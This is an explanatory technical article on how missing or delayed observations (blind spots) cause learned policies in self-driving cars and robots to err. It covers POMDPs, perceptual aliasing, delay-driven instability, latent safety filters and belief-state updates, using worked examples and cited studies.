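# Spatial and temporal blind spots in autonomous systems, and how they overturn a learned policy's behaviour

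## What a blind spot is in a system that learned its behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot or a software agent that operates a computer. Many of these systems now learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by hand for each situation. Engineers train a model on recorded driving, or on a very large number of simulated attempts, until it turns sensor readings into suitable actions. The learned rule for choosing actions is called the system's policy.

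A blind spot is a situation in which a policy errs because its observations lack information that the right action depends on. This can happen even when every component is working. In a spatial blind spot, the missing information is about something behind an obstacle, out of range, or of a kind that no onboard sensor measures. In a temporal blind spot, the missing information is about recent change, because the observation is old or the system has already discarded what it registered a few seconds ago.

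In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the term "blind spot" goes back to *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018). The paper uses it for situations where an agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment differs from the real world. In the paper's example, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances keeps driving on a real road when it should pull over for a nearby ambulance.

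### One control cycle of a self-driving car

A self-driving car runs the same loop several times a second. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide it into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors record the surroundings, perception software identifies objects and lanes in the recordings, a planner predicts what may happen next and picks a course, and low-level controllers operate the steering and brakes.

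Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026), in *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, report timings for a production computer built by Sony Honda Mobility and Honda. The camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds, and the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, delivers a scan every 50 milliseconds. A new computing cycle starts every 100 milliseconds, before the previous one has finished. On average, 296 milliseconds pass between the camera's shutter and the finished plan, in which time a car at 50 km/h covers about four metres. The measurements come from stationary and predefined scenarios, and the engineers expect more variation in busy traffic.

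In a spatial blind spot, information is missing before any of this computing starts. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the US road-safety regulator's investigation, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, by Waymo's account, suffered minor injuries. Education Week (2026) quotes the company's statement that the car detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that is right, the detector worked, and the problem was that the SUV blocked the sensors' view of the child until the last moment. The regulator is instead investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the hour and the other children nearby.

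Sensor range is a simpler limit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed the sensor ranges of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The lidar reached a little over 100 metres. The radar reached 180 metres within a 20-degree field, but only 65 metres across a 90-degree field. The cameras had no fixed range because it depended on the size and visibility of the object.

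Some blind spots remain however close the system gets, because none of its sensors measures the relevant quantity. An ordinary camera does not register temperature, so a hot stove and a cold one can produce the same image, and so can a wet road and an icy one. Lidar registers shape but not colour.

Delay builds up along the whole loop, and computing adds only part of it. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) breaks down the delay in a remotely driven vehicle, which totalled about 500 milliseconds. The researchers estimated, by subtracting the parts they could time directly, that the camera accounted for roughly 120 milliseconds and the steering controller and wheels for roughly 270. A faster processor would therefore have left most of the delay in place.

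With large models, though, computation can account for most of the delay. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports road tests of a large driving model called DriveVA, in which the median time from the newest camera frame to the finished plan was 1.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres in that time. Another model in the same comparison used two frames, and in the slowest 5% of cases the older frame was more than two seconds old when the plan was ready. Engineers who time only the model's computation underestimate the delay.

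Frames can also fail to arrive, or arrive out of sync. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that when several sensors' clocks differ, each reading may be plausible even though the combined readings match no state the world was ever in. Saito and colleagues ran their system without the common timing signal that triggers the camera and lidar together. Some software modules ran past their allotted time and others stopped before finishing.

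The last way a system can lose information over time is by discarding what its sensors have already recorded. In the Tempe crash, the car's radar first registered the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, about 5.6 seconds before impact, as Fortune (2019) reported from the NTSB's findings. The software then changed its classification of her several times. *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software reset its tracking with each new label and so lost the series of recorded positions that would have shown her moving into the car's path. A second and a half before impact, it was still planning to steer around an object it treated as stationary.

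Two simulator studies give rather different answers about how much delay a driving policy can tolerate. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a driving score of about 76 with 100 milliseconds of added delay, 50 with 500 milliseconds, and 11 with a full second, when the model successfully completed fewer than one route in a hundred. The longer delays also made the model decide less often, so the drop reflects infrequent decisions as well as old information. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a much lower limit. Its models completed over 90 per cent of routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, began to fail at about 150, and completed almost none at 200. Presumably the limit depends on the model, the speed and the road. Performance was still good at 100 milliseconds in both studies. With longer delays, the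 score in *SWIFT* fell fairly steadily, by six to eight points for each further 100 milliseconds, whereas the models in the other study went from near-perfect driving to frequent crashes within a single 100-millisecond increase.

### State, observation and policy

The standard mathematical description of this predicament is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six items:

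$$(S,\ A,\ T,\ R,\ \Omega,\ O)$$

*S* is the set of states, the ways the world can be. *A* is the set of actions. *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and *R* gives the reward. These four make up an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the true state. With the last two items, the agent receives observations instead. *Ω* is the set of possible observations, and *O* gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the resulting state. Partial observability is the general condition in which observations do not determine the state.

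The simplest policy for such a world maps the latest observation to an action. In Kaelbling and colleagues' example of a robot in an office building, the robot does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Choosing at random among several actions works somewhat better, because it keeps the robot from repeating the same loop forever. To do well, the robot needs memory. In the notation of *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy changes from $\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)$, which depends only on the current observation, to $\pi(\cdot \mid o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which depends on everything observed and done so far.

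A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how memory helps. Four squares lie in a row, and the third from the left is the goal. The other three look identical. A robot starts on one of those three, with equal probability, and tries to move east. Each move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, but at a wall the robot stays put. If it moves east and does not find the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without finding the goal, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot has received the same observation throughout, yet it is now probably on the last square and should turn back. These probabilities form a belief state, which contains all the information in the robot's history about where it is, provided the robot's model of its own movements is correct.

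The harder problem is aliasing, where two states that need different actions produce the same observation. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, introduced the term "perceptual aliasing" for internal representations that confuse different states of the world. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, gives the example of a robot whose sensors face forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, which it cannot tell from its current view.

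More training will not remove a blind spot if the policy's input stays the same. A policy returns the same action, or the same mixture of actions, whenever it receives the same input. As *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) observes, an agent could therefore know the best action for every state and still fail to act well, because it cannot determine which state it is in.

Aliasing does not always do harm. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that a deterministic policy that is valid everywhere exists if and only if, for each observation, all the states that can produce it share at least one valid action. For example, a delivery robot at a doorway may be unable to tell whether a person is behind the door. If waiting is acceptable in both cases, the robot can wait and lose only time. A car on a motorway, with a lorry close behind and an indistinct shape ahead, may have no such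 option. If the shape is a person, the car must brake hard; if it is a plastic bag, braking hard may cause a collision. Unless some other action is valid in both states, such as moving into an empty lane, no policy working from that observation can be right in both. Memory or another sensor helps only if it distinguishes the two states.

### Unfamiliar, aliased and stale inputs

"The system had never seen this before" accurately describes one kind of failure in a learned policy but misdescribes two others, though people often use it to explain any failure.

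An unfamiliar input, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), is unlike the data used to train the policy. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night. The images change, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. They distinguish this from leaving the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the designers make their safety claims. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside that domain, while a rare European sign is inside it. The model may still not have learned the European sign if it appears in only a handful of training images. More training data can, in principle, fix this kind of failure.

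An aliased input looks ordinary but doesn't show a difference that matters. Suppose a car approaches a bend on a cold morning, and the road ahead is either damp or covered in clear ice. The image looks the same in both cases and resembles thousands in the training set, so neither comparing it with the training data nor collecting more images of the same kind helps. To tell the two apart, the system needs a measurement of grip or temperature, or an earlier observation such as a wheel slipping on the previous bend.

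A stale input was accurate when the sensor recorded it but no longer is when the system acts on it. For example, a frame shows an empty crossing, but a child has stepped onto it in the second and a half since the frame was recorded. Here too the image is ordinary, and the only thing wrong with it is its age. The system can work out the age if the frame carries a reliable timestamp, but it cannot tell from the age what has changed. Memory can go stale in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe a stored map entry or remembered object that persists after the world has changed.

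These kinds of blind spot can overlap. An ambulance may appear in a camera image as an unfamiliar pattern of colours and lights. If the perception software then reduces it to "vehicle, 30 metres behind, 60 km/h", the planner receives the same description it would for an ordinary vehicle. The ambulance is then an unfamiliar input to the perception software and an aliased input to the planner, and checking only the planner's input would reveal nothing unusual. Wang and colleagues propose assigning each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. They add that a collision alone cannot establish which stage that was. It is also not known how often each kind of blind spot causes accidents on real roads, and the work they review on delayed and missing observations does not measure this.

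Researchers have proposed four main ways to keep a blind spot from causing a wrong action. The first is to rebuild the hidden state from memory and prediction, as the robot on its four squares does. The second is to assume the worst about whatever is hidden, for example by driving past a parked SUV as though a child stood behind it. The third is to add a runtime monitor, a separate check that scores whether the policy can still be trusted during operation and, if it can't, switches to a fallback such as slowing down or asking a person. The fourth is to give the system a wider or faster view so that it misses less. Engineers can combine these methods, but their advocates disagree about where to focus effort. They also disagree about whether a system can detect a blind spot from its own inputs, what it should do after detecting one, and whether any of these protections works when someone causes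 the blind spot on purpose.

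## How a blind spot turns a correct action into a harmful one

A policy can go from helpful to harmful without changing, because its input is missing something. How this happens depends on what is missing, and a few lines of arithmetic can show it in the two simplest cases.

### The truck and the ambulance

We can put numbers on the ambulance example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues. A self-driving car has a large vehicle alongside. Usually it is a truck, but with probability *p* it is an ambulance on a call, and the two produce the same observation. Driving on is worth +1 beside a truck, because the car makes progress, and −20 beside an ambulance, because the car blocks its way. Pulling over is worth 0 in both cases. These values are invented, but any small gain and large loss would have the same effect.

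The average value of driving on is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-20) = 1 - 21p$$

This is positive as long as *p* is below 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the car's best available policy is to drive on below that figure and pull over above it. If one large vehicle in a hundred is an ambulance, driving on earns 0.79 per encounter. On a road beside a hospital, where the figure might be one in ten, it loses 1.1. The image and the policy are the same on both roads. Only the proportion of ambulances differs, and the car can't detect that difference from any single observation.

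Choosing at random does not solve this problem. A car that pulls over with probability *q* earns (1 − *q*)(1 − 21*p*) on average, which always lies between the averages for the two fixed policies.

Below the threshold, driving on is the best choice for a car that can't tell trucks from ambulances, but it is still wrong every time the vehicle is an ambulance. A car that could tell them apart would drive past the trucks and pull over for the ambulances, earning an average of 1 − *p* per encounter. The missing information is therefore worth 20*p* per encounter below the threshold and 1 − *p* above it. It is worth most at the threshold, about 0.95. If only one large vehicle in ten thousand is an ambulance, it is worth 0.002. A designer who looks only at average reward would then see almost no reason to pay for a siren detector, although the car would still block every ambulance it met.

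A learned policy takes its value of *p* from its training data. In a simulator without ambulances, *p* is zero, so driving on always earns +1 and further training only reinforces that action. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' formal definition of a blind spot sets a stricter standard than average reward. A simulator state is a blind spot if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one real state that looks the same to the agent. The state with the large vehicle is therefore a blind spot whenever *p* is above zero, even where driving on is optimal on average.

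Under this definition, a single unacceptable outcome proves that a state is a blind spot, but acceptable outcomes can never rule one out, because the next real state behind the same observation may be the bad one. Suppose *p* is 5%, just over the threshold. A test car that meets 50 large vehicles has about an 8% chance of meeting no ambulance among them. It would then log 50 correct decisions in a row, even though its policy is wrong for that road.

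### Corrections based on an old reading

Delayed observations can cause harm even on an ordinary road, without any rare event. A policy that acts on them can be wrong for several steps in a row, even though each action is a sensible response to what it has measured.

Suppose a car has drifted one metre to the right of the centre of its lane. At each step, the policy steers back by 80% of the offset in its latest reading. Write *x*(*t*) for the true offset at step *t*, and *d* for the age of the reading in steps. Then

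$$x(t+1) = x(t) - 0.8\,x(t-d)$$

The table shows the car's offset in metres for three ages of reading. Negative numbers mean the car is left of centre. The car held its one-metre offset for a while before the corrections began, so the oldest readings are all 1.

| Step | Fresh reading | Reading one step old | Reading two steps old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
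| 2 | 0.04 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.76 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −1.56 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −1.08 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 2.15 |

With a fresh reading, each step cuts the error to a fifth. With a reading two steps old, the first correction works just as well and leaves the car 0.2 metres to the right of the centre. But the newest reading still puts it a full metre to the right, so the car steers another 0.8 metres left and crosses the centre. It should now steer right, but the reading still hasn't changed, so it steers left again, to −1.4. At step 6 the car is four centimetres from where it should be, and the policy responds to an old reading of −1.56 by moving it 1.25 metres away. By step 13 the offset has passed three metres, although each of these corrections would have been right two steps earlier.

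Whether the error dies out depends on the gain as well as the delay. The gain is the share of the measured error that the policy corrects at each step, 0.8 in this example. For a gain *k* and a delay of *d* steps, the error dies out if and only if

$$0 < k < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}$$

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, credits this condition to Levin and May and to Kuruklis, and extends it to systems with two variables. The limit on the gain is 2 for a fresh reading, 1 for a reading one step old, 0.62 at two steps, 0.45 at three and 0.15 at ten. So with a gain of 0.8, the car weaves but settles when the reading is one step old, and becomes unstable when it is two steps old.

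The delay is harmless if the gain is low enough. With a gain of 0.3 and the same two-step delay, the car overshoots by about a quarter of a metre and then settles. However, a lower gain corrects the error more slowly. With fresh readings, a gain of 0.3 leaves 70% of the error after one step, compared with 20% for a gain of 0.8. Training without delay therefore favours the high gain, which fails when the readings are late.

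For a controller that acts continuously, the limit is simpler. If it corrects the error at a rate of *k* per second, using a reading *τ* seconds old, the error dies out when

$$k\tau < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes the stages leading up to this limit, with time rescaled so that the gain is 1. While *kτ* is at most 1/*e*, about 0.37, the error falls smoothly to zero. Between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57, the error swings from one side to the other in shrinking swings, and beyond 1.57 the swings grow. The two limits agree when the delay is many steps long, because the stepwise condition is then close to *k*(*d* + ½) < π/2. The extra half step arises because the stepwise controller holds each action for a full step.

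The production driving computer that took 296 milliseconds from shutter to plan could correct at a rate of up to about 5.3 per second before the swings grew, or about 1.2 per second if the motion had to stay smooth. For the large driving model that took 1.5 seconds, the limits are about 1.05 and 0.25 per second, so a smooth correction would take several seconds. These figures are only a rough guide, because real cars do not obey a one-variable equation. Steering changes a car's heading before it changes its position, which adds lag, while a planner that predicts ahead can cancel some of that lag.

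Still, a stability limit may explain why driving collapsed so suddenly with added delay in one of the two simulator studies described earlier. Errors fade just below such a limit but grow at every step just above it, so a small extra delay can make a large difference. This is a guess, because neither study measured the gain of its models.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that use a real robot arm to insert pegs and assemble drawers, choosing an action ten times a second. The normal delay was about 40 milliseconds: 30 for the cameras, 5 for processing and 5 for the policy's computation. The arm moved smoothly, although training had not included varied delays. When the researchers slowed the policy's computation to 60 milliseconds, the arm jittered and performance dropped substantially. Late corrections would produce jitter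 like this, though the paper does not trace the cause.

Waiting for a fresh reading often fails too, even though it seems cautious. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) tested two simple responses to delay on simulated robot tasks with a limit of 50 steps. An agent that treated the latest reading as current did well under short delays but got worse quickly as they lengthened. An agent that paused until a new reading arrived succeeded only at the easiest task, and only when delays were short.

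*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements for vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that take images and an instruction and output robot movements. It added controlled delays in a simulator where the target moves. One model, π0.5, had to set a bowl down on a plate moving at 10 centimetres a second. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials without delay and 40.5% with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Its success rate at picking a bowl off a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74%. When the target was almost still, even a delay of 200 milliseconds changed the success rate by only a few percentage points.

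Much of the difference between tasks comes from their geometry. The bowl has to land within a 3-centimetre zone around the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. Dropping a package into a moving basket leaves more room for error because the basket's opening is 12 centimetres wide.

Part of the drop in success came from pauses in the arm's movement rather than from old observations. These models output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before it needs the next one. In the simplest arrangement, the arm stands still while the model computes the next chunk. At 200 milliseconds of delay, these pauses cut the arm's approach speed in the basket task by 34%, and the arm fell behind the basket. To separate the two effects, Wen and colleagues let the arm continue its old chunk during the computation, which removed the pauses but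 left the average age of the observations unchanged. Success in the basket task and at pulling open a moving drawer returned almost to the levels seen without delay. Success with the plate and the moving bowl did not reliably recover at 200 milliseconds.

They also express delay as an equivalent increase in the target's speed. In their fit for π0.5, a 200-millisecond delay with pauses makes the plate task about as hard as if the plate moved 1.9 times as fast, and stale observations account for roughly 70% of that increase. The drawer task becomes harder by a similar factor, almost entirely because of the pauses. The fit did not work for another model, GR00T N1.7, which often failed the plate task even with a nearly still plate and no delay. An engineer who sees success drop with delay should therefore check for pauses before attributing the drop to stale observations.

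### The controller that stayed on the hot plate

The truck and lane-keeping policies both pursue the right goal with poor information. Training on incomplete observations can also distort the goal itself. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports this distortion in safety filters, which check a robot's proposed actions and replace the dangerous ones.

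Their filters work inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen under a given action. The world model compresses each observation into a list of numbers called the latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change. A classifier gives each latent state *z* a safety score ℓ(*z*), which is below zero if the state is unsafe. The filter then learns the value of each action *a* by trial and error within the model's predictions:

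$$Q(z,a) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\}$$

Here *z′* is the predicted next state. The value is the worst safety score the robot will receive if it acts as safely as it can from then on. If the robot's ordinary policy proposes an action whose value is too low, the filter substitutes the action with the highest value. The robot can thus learn to avoid accidents without having any during this stage of training. But the filter gets all its information about danger from the latent state.

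The simulated test has a small vehicle on a flat surface with a round hot region in the middle. The vehicle heats up inside the region and cools down outside it, and it is unsafe once its heat passes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An infrared image shows the heat directly. An ordinary colour image shows no sign of the heat while the vehicle is inside the region. An overheated vehicle looks burnt only once it leaves, and it still looks burnt after it has cooled.

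Kim and colleagues started the vehicle inside the region, cool and at rest. The filter with colour and infrared images drove it out before it overheated, whereas the filter with only colour images kept it on the hot plate.

The value formula explains why. Inside the region, cool and overheated vehicles look alike, so the classifier cannot reliably score any of those states as unsafe. Outside, it can recognise a burnt vehicle. A predicted future in which the vehicle drives out may therefore contain a state that scores as unsafe, while a future in which it stays put does not. Staying gets the higher value. The filter has learned to avoid the visible sign of damage, and the surest way to do that is to remain where the damage is happening. (Policies that learn by imitation can fall for a comparable shortcut, copying their own last action.)

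The researchers then built the same situation with a real robot arm, which held a pan of wax over a hot plate. The wax was not to get hotter than 72°C. The ordinary policy left the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it in time. One filter used a colour camera, and the other used both a colour camera and an infrared camera. Both learned from 180 recorded movements in which a person lifted the pan by remote control, and the safety labels came from the infrared images. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

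The colour-only filter's main fault was that the fallback it had learned left the pan on the heat. Its timing varied a great deal, but on average it stepped in earlier than the filter with infrared, when the wax had a brightness of 0.59 in the infrared image, against 0.70 for the other filter and 0.75 at the limit. A recorded lift shows a likely reason for the bad fallback. The colour-only world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. Across the test sequences, false predictions of danger made up about 15% of all cases for this model and 0.4% for the model with infrared. Better labels would not have helped, because the colour-only filter had correct safety labels throughout its training but its input did not contain what they referred to.

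In another test, the missing information concerned the future. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once grains are on the plate, but it does not show beforehand whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the gripper gives some indication. Kim and colleagues let the arm spill rice in 50 trials with a full bottle, without intervening, and recorded the spill probability each world model had predicted. The colour-only model had predicted a probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch made that mistake once.

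This resembles the truck and ambulance examples. Half of the training recordings used an empty bottle, which never spills however far it tilts. A model that cannot tell empty bottles from full ones does best on average by predicting a value between the two, which is too low for every full bottle.

### Finding the gap before it does harm

Kim and colleagues propose a test for whether an observation contains the safety information at all. It uses mutual information, which measures how far an observation *X* reduces the uncertainty about a label *Y*, in this case "safe" or "unsafe":

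$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

*H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain it is before the observation is known, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the difference between them by *H*(*Y*) gives a scale from 0, where the observation contains no information about safety, to 1, where it fully determines the label. The researchers estimate this value by training a simple linear classifier on the model's encoding of the observation. The estimate is a lower bound, because a stronger classifier might extract more information.

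For the wax pan, the colour image scored 0.221 and the infrared image 0.801, but their accuracies were much closer, at 87% and 97%. Most moments in such data are safe, so a classifier can be right most of the time by nearly always answering "safe". An engineer who looked only at accuracy might well have approved the colour camera.

For the rice, the colour image passed the same test with a score of 0.962, but this is misleading because the score reflects how clearly the image shows spills after they happen. To test prediction, the researchers ran each world model 16 steps ahead without new observations and compared its safety predictions with what happened. The overall scores were still almost identical, at 0.988 for colour alone and 0.991 with touch, where 1 is perfect. The advantage of touch showed only in the cases where the two models disagreed, and the model with touch was right in about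 three quarters of those.

This limitation is serious in practice because a team with only a colour camera has no second model to compare with the first. In the wax experiment, even the safety labels came from infrared. An engineer can use the diagnostics to check whether a cheaper sensor can replace a better one available in the laboratory, but they are much less useful for finding a quantity that nobody thought to measure.

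### Two remedies and what they cost

Using infrared in training, but not in operation, fixed the problem with the wax pan. The world model still took only colour images as input, but it was trained to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from them. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The extra training could not add temperature information to the colour image, and the mutual-information score stayed low, at 0.15. But the model got better at predicting the effects of actions. A model that has learned how infrared images change when a pan leaves the heat can predict that lifting helps, even if it cannot estimate the wax's current temperature. The researchers could not establish whether a better latent state or better predictions made the difference. The filter still could not time its interventions well. It stepped in at an average brightness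 of 0.52, well short of the limit of 0.75, and its timing varied about three times as much as that of the filter with infrared. In a kitchen, such a robot would often take the pan off the heat long before it had to.

For the rice, Kim and colleagues kept the same world model but changed the threshold at which the filter intervenes. They used conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases so that the error rate stays near a chosen level. They used the 50 recorded spills to choose thresholds that should let about 12% of spills through. The filter had to stop any movement with a predicted spill probability of at least 24% for the model with touch, and at least 2% for the colour-only model, whose predictions were so often too low. The method assumes that later spills resemble the recorded ones.

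Both filters then let a full bottle pour in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. But when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials, and the colour-only filter allowed it in 18%.

The colour-only filter stopped 86% of pours from a full bottle and 82% from an empty one. It became safe by treating nearly every bottle as full, and was not far from a filter with no information about the contents, which would have stopped both equally often.

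In the truck example, if the two vehicles look exactly alike, a car that may miss only 12% of ambulances must also pull over for 88% of trucks. Where one large vehicle in ten is an ambulance, this cuts the average loss from 1.1 to 0.13 per encounter. Where one in a hundred is, it cuts the average gain from 0.79 to 0.09. Calibration of this kind sets the share of dangerous cases that the system misses, however common those cases are. Whether the added caution improves the average outcome still depends on *p*.

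### Information that the model discards

A system's encoder can also create aliasing by discarding information that the sensors recorded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if an action is safe in one state and dangerous in another, and the encoder gives both states the same latent state, any safety filter that uses only the latent state and the action will be wrong about one of them. The same is true of any detector that uses only the latent state.

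One experiment used a simulated maze through which a planner steers a ball. A block is placed at random in the maze. The camera image shows the block, but the ball's position and speed do not reveal it. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's location, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter built on the planner's ordinary world model told none of the pairs apart. The encoder had been trained only to support predictions of the ball's motion, and the latent state retained almost no information about the block. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs told apart to only 10%. A separate encoder trained on the safety labels alone reached 86%.

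Mootz and colleagues measure how cautious a filter must be when the latent state is poor. They group recorded actions that have similar latent states and similar pushes, then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose group also contains a dangerous one. A filter that treats all actions in a group the same way must refuse at least that share of safe actions to block every recorded dangerous action. The overlap was 96–97% for the ordinary world model and 44–46% for the separate encoder.

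The actual filters were finer than this, since a trained classifier can separate cases within a group. All used conformal calibration to let through about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter on the ordinary latent state rejected 30% of safe actions, and the one on the separate encoder rejected 16%. The planner reached 39% of the reachable goals with the ordinary latent state and 72% with the separate encoder, as many as with no filter. However, it hit walls in 6% of runs with the separate encoder, compared with 1% with the ordinary latent state.

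The 2% figure is also an average over all dangerous actions, and a filter that has the ball's position can easily avoid most of the walls. Among the dangers that only the block created, the filter on the ordinary latent state let through 15%, and the one on the separate encoder let through 3%. A filter can therefore meet its overall safety target while missing dangers in its blind spot at several times its average rate.

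These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The numbers may not carry over to other settings, but the proof does, and it distinguishes two repairs that are easy to confuse. A second encoder can recover the block because the image contains it. If wax looks the same hot or cold, the system needs another sensor or a record of how long the pan has been on the heat.

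## The case for rebuilding what the system cannot see

The case for rebuilding the hidden state is that information missing from the latest observation is often present in the system's earlier observations or past actions. For example, a single camera frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving, but two consecutive frames do. On this view, engineers should give the policy a way to use that history, through a memory, an explicit belief about the hidden state, or a record of how old its observations are.

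McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning for computer security, that a policy can be optimal in simulation and still have blind spots in operation because its designers treated a partially observable task as fully observable. They recommend describing such a task as a POMDP from the start, then adding memory or a model of the unobserved part.

### Updating a belief

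The robot on its four squares kept a belief state, with a probability for each place it might be. To update a belief state, a system first predicts how the world may have changed, then reweights each possibility by how well it explains the new observation. In the POMDP notation introduced earlier,

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid a, s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum is the prediction, and *O* reweights it. The ∝ sign means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

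Suppose a car is approaching a parked van that may have someone standing behind it, and the car's camera can see the gap beneath the van. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the car starts by assigning a 10% probability to someone being there. From one step to the next, a person behind the van has a 90% chance of staying, and if nobody is there, there is a 2% chance that someone arrives. The camera registers movement in the gap 60% of the time when someone is there. Leaves and shadows cause it to register movement 5% of the time when nobody is.

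The predicted probability that someone is there is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.108. If the camera now registers movement, the weight for "someone" is 0.108 × 0.6 = 0.0648 and the weight for "nobody" is 0.892 × 0.05 = 0.0446. Scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives a 59% belief that someone is there. Two more steps without movement lower it to 33% and then 16%.

On a second street, the car starts with the same 10% estimate of the probability of danger, but it detects no movement in any of the three steps and its estimate falls to 1.9%. The latest observation is identical on both streets, so a policy without memory has to treat them alike. If the values from the truck and ambulance example apply here, slowing down is the better choice whenever the probability of danger is above 4.8%. A car with a belief state would therefore slow down on the first street and keep going on the second.

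This depends on the assumed probabilities. If the designers set both the starting belief and the chance of an arrival to zero, the belief stays at zero whatever the camera registers. A simulator without ambulances includes a similar assumption. The probability of an observation must also differ between the two states. If movement were equally likely with and without a person, it would cancel out of the calculation and leave only the prediction. The colour image of the wax pan came close to that.

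Most real tasks have far too many states for this exact calculation, so engineers usually approximate it by giving the policy several recent observations at once, or by using a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from step to step. Training then determines what the summary retains.

Many researchers skip even the approximation. McFadden and colleagues examined 66 influential studies, published from 2018 to 2025, of reinforcement learning for security tasks such as intrusion detection and network defence. Twenty clearly treated a partially observable task as fully observable, and another 20 did so in part. Eight of these 40 acknowledged the problem but did nothing about it. The remaining 26 either handled it or had no such problem, so at least 61% of the studies that faced partial observability mishandled it. Two reviewers rated each study and chose the milder rating where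 the evidence was ambiguous.

They also repaired one of these systems, an agent that tests web applications by constructing malicious scripts. Its original input used a single feature for several HTML tags, so different scripts could produce the same input. Giving the tags separate features enlarged the input from 47 values to 53 and raised the average share of vulnerabilities found from 75.2% to 85.3% over 20 runs. The 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. This agent did not need a memory, because the missing information was available and the designers had discarded it by combining the tags into one feature.

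### Old observations and recent actions

Constant delay is the case where rebuilding has the firmest theoretical support. Suppose each observation shows the full state but arrives *d* steps late. At time *t*, the agent has the state from *d* steps ago and can remember every action it has taken since:

$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\ a_{t-d},\ a_{t-d+1},\ \ldots,\ a_{t-1})$$

When observations arrive *d* steps late, the delay-augmented state combines the latest available observation, from time *t* − *d*, with the actions taken since. The transition probabilities *T* give the likely states one step after that observation, given the first remembered action. Applying *T* again with the second action gives the likely states a step later, and after *d* applications the agent has a belief about the present state. Observations from before *t* − *d* add nothing to this belief, because the next state depends only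 on the current state and action.

When the agent chooses a new action, that action joins the list, the oldest one drops off, and the next delayed observation arrives. The probabilities for that observation depend only on *x*. The delayed problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state, so standard learning methods apply again. No policy that uses the agent's full history can do better than the best policy that uses *x*.

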